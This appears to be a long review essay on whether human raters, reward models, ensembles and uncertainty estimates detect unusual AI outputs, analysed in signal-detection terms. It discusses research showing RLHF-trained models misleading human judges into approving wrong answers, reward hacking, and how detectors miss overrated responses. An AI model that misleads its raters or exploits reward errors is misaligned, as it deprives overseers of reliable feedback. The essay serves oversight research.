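Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the correctness of a model's outputs before and after it was trained for high reward using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Out-of-distribution here therefore means different from the starting model's usual output. The researchers did not ask whether anything seemed unusual.

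Thirty-five people did a reading task, in which they saw the model's choice and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. Ten students did a programming task, in which they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. The team used 250 questions per task and did not tell raters which version of the model had produced each output.

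| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than the starting ones, yet people approved their outputs more often. This could reflect a change in readiness to approve (c), in sensitivity (d'), or in both. In the reading task the model was right about half the time, so a person who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. Greater readiness to approve could therefore explain an error rate of 48.2%, but hardly one of 58.5%. In that second case, people seem to have approved wrong answers more often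 than right ones, which is negative sensitivity.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages at all. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, though it could still reward persuasive arguments. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, but their paper does not mention it.

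Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. They did not rerun the other two conditions or repeat the human study. The original error rates still describe how people judged those outputs, but they do not show that standard training makes outputs harder to judge.

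### Warnings, labels and stated base rates

Developers often add a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. The notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it would probably change c more than d'. In the earlier table of three raters, a warning might lead rater B to respond like rater C, who catches more OOD replies but also raises more false alarms.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction of this kind. The evidence is indirect because the 131 participants sorted images with an AI's advice and did not have to say whether the AI's output was unusual. In two of the four experiments they sorted abstract shapes into two types, and in the other two they distinguished photographs from AI-generated pictures. Everyone first sorted 216 images alone and later returned to sort them with advice.

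The researchers invented the advice so that they could control its quality. Its accuracy started at about 90%, dropped in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%. They told one group that the AI was good at the task but could make errors, and that they should use its classifications. They told the other group the same thing, but added that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

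Advice raised d' by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the other group. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction did not help and if anything made performance worse, but the difference is tiny and the intervals overlap. The cautious group does look slightly worse off when the results are split by whether the advice was correct. It gained reliably less from correct advice, by 0.13. It also lost 0.07 less from wrong advice, but that could be chance. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit.

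The acceptance rates give a more direct check on d' and c if agreement with correct advice counts as a hit and agreement with wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate was 85.1% and the false-alarm rate 44.2% in the cautious group, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% in the other. Sensitivity to the quality of the advice (d') was therefore about 1.19 in the cautious group and 1.17 in the other, while c was −0.45 and −0.49. The instruction made people slightly more reluctant to agree but essentially no better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups knew that the AI made errors, so a comparison with people who had not been warned at all might show a larger effect.

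Participants' trust also fell as the advice got worse, but only after accuracy had dropped to 60% and then 45%. The earlier drop from 90% to 75% made no clear difference. Participants may have needed a larger departure from the adviser's usual performance, or more time, before they trusted it less.

The timing of a warning may matter too. Peters and Scharlau summarise one study in which a disclaimer shown before a chatbot conversation did not change people's attitudes to its output, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. Relying less on a chatbot does not necessarily mean judging its answers better, because someone who distrusts every answer equally also relies less on the wrong ones.

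Like a general warning, a notice that every reply comes from an AI gives raters no information about which replies are unusual, although it might lead them to look for different clues, as the question did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. An accurate label on particular replies adds evidence about those replies, so it can raise d'.

Telling raters the base rate, the share of replies that are OOD, should also shift their criterion. For a rater with a d' of 1 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best c is 0 if half the replies are OOD and about 2.2 if one in ten is, and at 2.2 the rater would catch fewer than 5% of OOD replies. Truthfully telling rational raters that OOD replies are rare could therefore make them almost stop reporting them, unless the instructions also say that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A later section covers how language models respond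 to a stated base rate.

### What a rating question could ask instead

To learn whether raters notice unusual replies, a developer has to ask them directly how unusual a reply is and tell them what to compare it with. For example, the developer could show raters five of the chatbot's replies to similar requests, then a new reply, and ask, "How different is the new reply from these?" Raters then don't have to rely on memory, and the question doesn't suggest that a different reply must be a bad one.

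Graded answers would suit this better than yes or no, since the developer could then calculate an AUC and choose a threshold later. Raters also need a way to say they can't tell. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, because a forced answer may not reflect any real preference. It also advises developers not to penalise raters for using the option, and to track how often they do, since frequent use may mean the criteria are unclear. An analyst who drops those answers will overestimate d', as the section on signal detection showed.

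Questions about quality should be separate and just as specific. The same paper warns that raters may share values and still disagree about what words like "helpful" mean. For factual accuracy, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offers a workable method. Its raters searched online, classified one sentence at a time as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or "Can't Confidently Assess", and rated their own confidence. Raters who judge single sentences might miss a strange pattern across a whole reply, so this method would not replace the question about difference.

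Different people should rate difference and quality, because an overall impression can influence specific judgements, and a specific question can change the overall score. Even careful wording needs testing. A developer could mix known OOD replies with ordinary ones, randomly assign raters to the new wording or an existing one, and compare d' and c. If only c changed, the new wording would have made raters more suspicious without making them better at telling OOD replies from ordinary ones.

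## Does feedback make people better at detection, or only more suspicious?

Feedback can make people better at detection or only more suspicious, and distinguishing the two requires counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Nearly all the studies use human writing or real photographs as the reference distribution, so they test whether people learn to recognise AI material. They provide little evidence on whether people learn to notice when a model's output becomes unusual.

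Feedback on whether their verdicts were right might help raters drop misleading cues or find better ones, which would raise their sensitivity (d'). It might instead shift their threshold for flagging an output (c). It might also bring their confidence in line with their accuracy. This is useful even when d' stays low, because raters who know which of their verdicts are guesses can pass those items to someone else.

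Suppose a rater flags 31% of AI texts and 16% of human ones, and training then changes the rater in one of two ways:

| Rater | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 16% | about 0.5 | about 0.75 |
| After, more suspicious | 69% | 50% | about 0.5 | about −0.25 |
| After, better at telling texts apart | 40% | 11% | about 1 | about 0.75 |

The suspicious rater catches more than twice as many AI texts as before but is no better at telling them from human texts. This rater's accuracy also rises slightly, from 57.5% to 59.5% if half the texts are by AI, because the new threshold is less extreme. The rater who has improved at detection raises their catch rate by only nine percentage points. A trainer who counted only catches would therefore prefer the course that made raters more suspicious to the one that made them better at detection.

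### Three practice texts

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested three short training methods on crowdworkers, who then judged five passages of a little over 100 words each. The passages were stories, local news or recipes, written by either people or GPT-3. The first method was a set of instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The second used three practice texts, with the answer and an explanation after each guess. The third paired each practice text with one from the other source.

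The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall, from which one can work out approximate hit and false-alarm rates. Averaged over the three genres, they are:

| Training | GPT-3 texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Paired examples | 50% | 45% | 53% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

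Only the examples course produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy overall, and the gain was not significant in any single genre. Paired examples mostly made readers more suspicious. After seeing them, readers flagged 46% of GPT-3 recipes and 45% of human recipes as machine-written, up from 34% of each. Some extra suspicion was reasonable, since untrained readers had answered "human" about two-thirds of the time.

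Training with examples also changed what readers paid attention to. The share of their comments about content, rather than style or grammar, doubled from 25% to 50%. They also became more confident, answering "definitely" about 65% of the time instead of 50%, although their accuracy rose by only five percentage points.

### Playing for points

Three practice texts may be too few. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues gave university students far more practice in *Real or Fake Text?* (2023). In their game, a passage begins with human writing and usually switches to a language model's continuation within ten sentences. Players see one sentence at a time and stop when they think the machine has taken over. The game then reveals the source of every sentence. Over about 21,600 guesses, mostly on text from GPT-2 models, players picked the exact boundary 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

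Every player got this feedback, but only one of two groups improved. The first group received basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour's play. Their scores were unrelated to the number of rounds they played (correlation −0.05). The second group received a detailed guide to machine errors and earned credit in proportion to their points, and their scores rose with practice (correlation 0.53). Feedback evidently wasn't enough by itself here, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the incentive or the guide made the difference. Players who said they had read the guide tended to score higher, although keener students may have been more likely to read it.

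The score also mixes sensitivity with caution. An exact guess earned five points, a late one lost a point for each sentence of delay, and an early one earned nothing. A player who learned only to wait a little longer could therefore score higher without getting better at telling the sentences apart. Some students found they could earn points by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers removed the rounds that looked suspicious.

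### An answer after every pair

The best evidence that feedback itself improves discrimination comes from a forced-choice experiment, where general suspicion can't help. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 randomly chosen pairs of passages, with about 100 words in each passage. Each pair contained two continuations of the same document, one by its original author and one by GPT-4o. Participants said which was human and how confident they were. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the right answer after each pair.

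People without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.2, and people with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, a d' of about 0.55. These averages include the early trials, before anyone had learned much. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group, while the group without feedback did not improve.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from people giving up wrong ideas. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when that assumption was true as when it was false, compared with about three times as high with feedback. People without feedback also did better when GPT-4o's passage was more formal and static than the human one, as they apparently expected AI writing to be, and feedback largely removed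 this effect. A few people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, but nobody in the feedback group was, presumably because anyone with a mistaken rule soon found out from the answers.

The results for confidence are less clear. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below chance. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, but the overall link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The preprint is titled *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025), but its data are stronger evidence that feedback corrected harmful overconfidence than that people learned which of their answers to doubt.

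Feedback doesn't always improve detection. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch and colleagues also tried immediate feedback on the profiles described earlier and saw no improvement. Those profiles may have contained fewer usable clues.

### Training on images

Research on images has directly measured both d' and c, with real photographs as the reference. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, had 32 US government analysts judge 40 images, attend a 30-minute talk, and judge 40 more. The talk covered faults such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin and impossible shadows.

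The training showed 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which could have taught people to answer "AI" more often. But the real images also contained flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. Sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while the criterion, or threshold for answering "AI", moved by −0.12, slightly towards answering "AI" (p = 0.23). With so few people, a p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the threshold didn't change, but the rise in d' means that greater suspicion can't fully explain the change in people's answers.

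The paper also attributes the improvement mainly to real images, where it reports a gain of 14.2 percentage points, but its analysis does not support this. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the talk and a second set afterwards, and the other half judged them in the opposite order. The 14.2 points are the change in one half's accuracy minus the change in the other's. Both halves attended the talk, so its effect cancels out, and the difference reflects how much easier one set was. Comparing accuracy on the same images before and after the talk, using the paper's own estimates, gives gains of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, which fit the reported changes in d' and c. The gain in overall accuracy is then between 5 and 6 points, not the 9 in the paper's abstract.

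There was also no group that judged 80 images without any training, so practice may have contributed.

Training people to detect AI-generated faces has often made them more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier study in which training raised accuracy on AI portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5 points. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, with 184 participants, also found that a short training session made people better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones.

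In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on both single faces and pairs, so we can check whether a shift in their threshold for calling a face AI-generated explains the gain from training. The five-minute training showed people defects in AI faces, such as three incisors where there should be four, and gave feedback on ten trials. Different people took part in each condition. Some were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

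| Participants | d', one face | c, one face | d', two faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | −0.49 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary, trained | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.58 |

Training made people both more willing to call a single face fake and better at telling fake faces from real ones. Their sensitivity (d') rose even when they had to choose between two faces, a task where that willingness makes no difference. The gain in d' was only about half as large with pairs as with single faces, possibly because a shift in threshold can alter the measured d' when the distributions for real and fake faces differ in width. For ordinary participants, training mainly removed a tendency to find AI faces more convincing than real ones, and they performed at chance afterward.

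### New models, longer texts, later dates

Clark and colleagues tested people on the same model they had learned from, as did Milička and colleagues, so neither study can show whether the learning would carry over to a different model. Automated detectors often fail when the model changes. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports near state-of-the-art accuracy when the training and test texts came from the same collection, and a substantial drop when the subject area or the generating model changed. People may generalise better than these detectors. Most of the expert raters did when they judged text from o1-Pro, but they had much more experience than 17 pairs can provide.

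There is a little more evidence about whether detection skills carry over between genres. Milička and colleagues drew their pairs from a deliberately varied collection, so participants are unlikely to have improved by learning the cues of a single genre. But some cues are specific to a genre. Dugan and colleagues suggest that players found machine-written recipes easier to spot because they could check each step against the list of ingredients. This check can catch a step that adds cream when the list has none, but it can't be applied to a political speech.

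The effect of text length is untested. The text experiments used passages of around 100 words or ten sentences, but some of the clues that experts relied on, such as the same invented names recurring across articles, appear only over much more text.

These experiments also did not show how long the learning lasts, since the researchers measured it during the training session or straight afterwards. The review *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) mentions that English teachers' accuracy on AI-written essays rose from 61% to 67% after minimal exposure and self-training, but does not say whether the gain lasted. In a related field, Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which improved Americans' judgement at first but had no lasting effect.

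### Faults that nobody has shown the rater

Suppose a developer trains raters with feedback on replies that repeat themselves, cite invented sources or refuse harmless requests. Later the chatbot starts to answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Rules about those earlier faults won't help raters catch this. The training could still help if it gave raters a better idea of what ordinary replies are like, because any departure would then stand out more. In that case it would make sense to show them many ordinary replies, including odd but acceptable ones, as the analysts' training did on a small scale with its seven real images. But the training might only make raters warier, so that they flagged more ordinary replies as well as more of the new fault.

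To find out, an experimenter could train people on some kinds of fault, test them on another kind, and compare their d' with that of untrained people. None of the training studies above reports this comparison.

Dugan and colleagues did include something similar as an attention check. In 100 rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text. The researchers expected players to spot the switch easily, but the average score was only 2.75 out of 5, though this was higher than for any of the language models. Some players were probably careless. Others may have looked for signs of machine writing and found none, since people wrote both articles.

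Experienced people can also miss certain kinds of AI writing. Milička and colleagues summarise a study in which experienced teachers were slightly better than novices at telling AI essays from students' when the essays were good, but could not tell them apart when the essays were poor. The study attributed this to the teachers not realising that an AI could write badly on purpose.

### Exposure without answers

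Reading a lot of AI text is a poor substitute for feedback if readers aren't told which text is AI-generated. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who had seen more mixed human and AI content online were no better at detection, and suggest that such exposure may make AI text seem more human. If so, AI text becomes part of the reader's reference distribution and stops looking unusual. In the Czech experiment, too, how often people used AI had no reliable effect in either group.

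The frequent users whom Russell and colleagues tested were highly accurate without trial-by-trial feedback, but their earlier experience had come with labels, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then edits it knows who wrote the draft. Readers who suspect that a book is AI-written usually get no such confirmation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that make this accusation, leaves open whether the accusations reflect recognition, mistakes or both.

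Raters who compare chatbot replies are mostly in the position of the suspicious reader, because most pairs have no answer key and nobody could tell them whether they were right to find a reply odd. Published evidence only partly supports this. Clark and colleagues observe that crowdsourcing studies of human writing often include extensive training and quality checks, while evaluations of machine text usually leave them out. They suspect researchers assume that a rater needs only to be fluent in the language. But their observation describes academic evaluations in 2021 and doesn't establish how much feedback AI companies now give the people who supply their preference data.

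A developer could give raters feedback by mixing replies with known faults into a set of ordinary ones and revealing the answer after each judgement. Telling raters how often they agree with their colleagues would be easier, but it would teach them to match their colleagues rather than to spot faults. If one rater in five notices a strange reply and the others miss it, this feedback would lead the one who noticed to think they were wrong.

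## Does a reward model's score show that a response is unfamiliar?

This section uses the reward model's own training data as the reference distribution. A reward model gives each response a single score, which developers train to track preference, not familiarity. Unfamiliarity might still affect the score in ways a developer could use. The model might score two unfamiliar responses nearly alike, making it less confident about which is better, or it might give both low scores.

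LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran an early test of both ideas in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They studied one small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, so their figures are a baseline and don't describe current systems. The model had been trained on people's choices between pairs of English summaries, and the test used more pairs of the same kind.

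### Confidence in translated text

The team machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, German and Spanish. They then measured how often the reward model gave the preferred summary the higher score, and how well its confidence matched its accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley-Terry probability, which depends on the gap between the two scores.

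The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Choices are sorted into ten bands by confidence, and the ECE is the average difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of choices in each. If a model is 90% confident about half of its choices but right on 70% of them, and 60% confident about the other half and right on 60%, its ECE is 10%.

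| Text translated | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did much more harm than translating the prompts. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence would then have been about 87% on English text and 86% with translated responses, even though accuracy fell by nearly seven points. With translated prompts, average confidence would have fallen to 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, which would explain why calibration improved.

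Some of the lost accuracy may come from the test data rather than the model. Translation software can obscure what made one summary better than the other, and a French-speaking rater might have disagreed with some of the original choices.

### Slightly strange and very strange responses

LeVine and colleagues also controlled the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. At a 25% chance per word, one prompt contained the words "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". On slightly scrambled responses (near-OOD), accuracy fell faster than confidence, leaving the model badly overconfident. Confidence also fell when responses were heavily scrambled (far-OOD), and calibration became better than on untouched text.

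The results for translated text were similar to those for about 15% scrambling. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the model was pretrained on many languages and so represented French and English similarly. If so, a response that an English-speaking rater could not read was near-OOD for the reward model.

Good calibration on heavily scrambled text is easy to achieve, because a model that gives two strings of random words nearly equal scores has a confidence near 50% and will be right about half the time. The researchers also warn that the original preference may no longer hold once a summary is mostly noise.

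Near-OOD responses are more dangerous than far-OOD ones because the reward model makes more mistakes on them than on familiar responses but is just as confident. A developer who sends low-confidence pairs to human raters would not send these. Optimisation is also likely to reach near-OOD responses first, since it starts from the language model's ordinary output and the KL penalty keeps it from moving far. Anyone reading the outputs would notice random words but could easily miss a small change in style or argument.

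These tests also omit the comparison that matters most in best-of-N selection, which is between an unfamiliar response and familiar ones. LeVine and colleagues shifted both responses in a pair together. A reward model could have suitably low confidence about which of two unfamiliar responses is better and still score both above a good familiar one.

When the prompts were completely random, the reward model's accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. The model seems to have judged summaries largely without reference to the source text. It would probably react weakly to a fluent reply to the wrong question, a fault that human raters almost always penalised in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

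### Using the level of the scores

The other idea is to look at how high the scores are, regardless of the gap between them. LeVine and colleagues do this with a method borrowed from image classification. A classifier gives each class c a score L_c and converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each e^(L_c) by the sum of all of them. The probabilities don't show how large the sum was, which may be informative. Training raises a class's score on inputs that resemble that class's examples, so a small sum suggests that the input resembles none of the classes. The *energy score* is the negative logarithm of the sum, so a high value suggests an unfamiliar input.

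For a reward model, the two responses take the place of the classes. With scores r₀ and r₁,

S = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)).

The method needs only the scores, while other detectors need the network's internal features (see the next section) or the training data, which developers do not always release. On scrambled text, the energy score also worked better than using low confidence as the warning sign.

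| Text translated | AUC | d' (approximate) | False alarms when 95% of shifted pairs are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.73 | 0.86 | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 0.63 | 0.47 | 71.5% |
| Both | 0.77 | 1.05 | 60.2% |

The d' values assume equal bell curves, and the false-alarm rates suggest that the real curves were different. With equal curves and a d' of 0.47, catching 95% of the translated prompts would cause about 88% false alarms. The last column also depends on a convention that LeVine and colleagues do not spell out. Some studies of OOD detection set the threshold so that 95% of *ordinary* items pass, in which case 71.5% is the share of shifted pairs that pass as well. The detector is weak on either reading. (What a given false-alarm rate costs depends on how rare OOD outputs are, the subject of a later section.)

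This result looks even weaker given how easy the text was to tell apart. A simple program can distinguish French from English almost perfectly, so an ideal observer's AUC would have been close to 1. The scores lost most of that information. Detection improved as the scrambling got heavier, so the energy score is least useful for near-OOD responses, where confidence is also most misleading.

### Overrated responses look familiar

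The sum in the formula is mostly made up of its larger term. S is never above minus the higher score, and never more than 0.69 below it, so the detector is roughly the higher of the two rewards with its sign reversed. Three pairs show what this does:

| Scores | Confidence in the higher-scoring response | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | −2.3 |
| −1 and −2 | 73% | +0.7 |
| 6 and 1 | 99% | −6.0 |

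Suppose 2 and 1 are typical scores for ordinary responses. The pair with scores of −1 and −2 then looks unfamiliar, as intended. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives a 6 to a strange response that deserves a 2. The pair containing this response looks the most familiar of the three.

This is an inference from the formula, since LeVine and colleagues tested translated and scrambled text, not optimised responses. But it is hard to see how the detector could avoid the problem, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour high scores and therefore low values of S. The detector would easily have accepted as familiar the overrated responses that won in the opening section's worked example. It can catch unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores low, but selection would discard most of those anyway.

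Nalisnick and colleagues flagged images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Doing the same with reward scores would catch the 6 but would also flag excellent responses.

### Scores without a fixed zero

The score pairs (2, 1) and (−1, −2) differ by 3 in S, although the reward model's preference is identical in both. Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences, so it treats the two pairs the same. Adding 3 to every score would shift all values of S equally and leave the AUC unchanged. But adding 3 to both scores on only some prompts would fit the raters' choices just as well, and could give two equally ordinary pairs very different values of S.

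Because one network scores every prompt, the overall level of its scores can vary only so much between prompts. Like the reward model's loss, the standard training loss for classifiers ignores a constant added to every class's score, yet the energy score often detects inputs that are unfamiliar to a classifier. But nothing in a reward model's training makes the level track familiarity. Training on numerical ratings instead of comparisons would determine the level, but would tie it to quality.

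*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared each response's reward score with its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The two did not match on most prompts, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt. The paper calls this miscalibration, which is different from a high expected calibration error (ECE).

Balashankar and colleagues propose replacing the reward model's score with the response's percentile among the starting model's responses to that prompt. A percentile has the same meaning on every prompt, and a wildly inflated score counts for no more than one that just beats all the others. They report that training on percentiles reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward.

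### Two ways to compute a reward

Later studies cover more and larger models, but most test whether a reward model still picks the better response after a shift, not whether its score reveals the shift.

Several compare explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score, with implicit ones. An implicit reward model is a by-product of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferences. The reward of a response y to a prompt x is

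r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. Since this reward is built from probabilities, one might expect it to fall when a response is unusual. But if odd wording makes a response a thousand times less probable under both models, the ratio stays the same and so does the reward.

Lin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, with explicit models more accurate in 52% of comparisons. Both types lost accuracy on data from other sources, where explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Implicit models also did worse when the team tested prompt shift and response shift separately, but the team ran those tests with only one model, which had 2 billion parameters.

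Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a likely reason and an important exception. They trained both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same chat, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
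| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A small experiment shows why wording matters so much to implicit models. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer answers such as "yes" and "sure" to answers such as "no" and "never", then tested them on new wordings such as "certainly" and "nope". The explicit models were always right. The implicit models were right about 2% of the time, so they had reversed the preference rather than become unsure. An implicit model rewards "yes" by making it more probable, which can take probability away from other words that would fit there, including "certainly". An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, in which "yes" and "certainly" are close together.

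The exception is the shift from chat to maths and code, where the implicit models were ten points better. Neither type is safer under every shift, and both types performed at chance on chat and code when trained on maths.

### Newer models under small changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of strong reward models. It altered RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, in 28 ways that should not change which response ranks higher, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around the text. All ten leading models lost accuracy. In RewardBench's maths items, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below chance. The best of the seven conventional reward models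 lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to which model will stay accurate when the text is altered.

Even where accuracy held, the raw scores often changed drastically. This is a problem for a detector based on score levels, because a harmless format change could move S as much as a real fault does.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On chat, this reduced the loss of accuracy from the alterations from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the unaltered pairs also fell by about 3 points. The training helped even with kinds of alteration it had not included. However, it probably makes unusual wording harder to detect, because the wording then has less effect on the score.

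Newer models still have this problem. *Reward Auditor* (2025) ran significance tests with ten kinds of perturbation, and both of the Skywork V2 reward models it lists gave significant results on chat for all ten. Statistical significance does not measure how large the effects were. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reworded task descriptions given to models that watch a robot and judge whether it has done a task. GPT-5.1's inconsistency score was 0.15 when single words changed and 0.30 when the description switched between the action and its goal. Dedicated reward models stayed below 0.12. The paper treats accuracy and consistency as separate properties, because a model can be right on average and still change its verdict when someone rephrases the task.

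Calibration has improved on familiar material. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 5.2% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for a baseline, measured on three grades of quality instead of pairs. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8% on another benchmark, after fitting two constants that convert score gaps into confidence. The constants were fitted on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, so the test involved no distribution shift. The same constants would apply to every later response, including unfamiliar ones. If a gap of two points corresponds to 88% accuracy on familiar text and 70% on slightly unfamiliar text, no single conversion is right for both.

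Evidence from a related kind of model suggests that this happens in practice. *Process reward models* estimate, partway through a solution, how likely it is to succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models consistently overestimated the chance of success, and that several existing corrections did poorly on out-of-distribution problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The paper's own method, which trains the model further, did better on those problems. Other reward models output an uncertainty estimate along with the score, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such designs.

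## Do uncertainty estimates and internal features detect what the score misses?

A reward model's score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An estimate of the score's uncertainty might show this, and so might the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes from a response before reducing them to a score. A developer could use either to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses or to decide which responses a person should check.

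### What an ensemble's spread measures

An ensemble is a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings. The developer takes the mean of the K members' scores as the reward, r, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, u. The scores should be similar where the comparisons determine what the score should be, and should vary more elsewhere because each member keeps more of its random starting point. The standard deviation is therefore meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data.

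A Bradley-Terry probability doesn't show how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Suppose three models put the gap between two responses at 0.1, 0 and −0.1 points, and the gap between two other responses at 3, 0 and −3. The mean gap is zero for both pairs, so the ensemble's confidence is 50% for both. But all three models score the first pair as nearly equal, while their estimates for the second pair differ by up to 6 points.

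The spread between members' scores can also be meaningless, because scores have no fixed zero. If one member scores every response 3 points higher than another does, the two imply identical preferences, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 2.1. *RewardUQ*, which compares several designs, uses a training penalty that pulls every member's scores towards zero. A second penalty keeps each member close to its own starting point so that the members do not all become alike.

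Members can also agree and be wrong. Suppose the longer answer won in almost every training comparison, and three members then score a padded, repetitive answer and the short, unfamiliar proof about the square root of 2:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Spread | Mean minus spread | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar proof | 1, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4 |

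All three ensemble members learned to score longer answers higher, so they give the padded answer similar scores. Subtracting the spread in scores increases the padded answer's lead over the better answer from 3 points to 4.9.

### Uncertainty from one linear head

A *Bayesian linear head* gets an uncertainty estimate from a single model. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of features, z, and the score is a weighted sum of them, r = θᵀz. Before training, the method treats every weight in θ as uncertain. Each comparison then narrows the uncertainty about the features in which the two responses differ. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested,

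- H = λI + the sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, and
- u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

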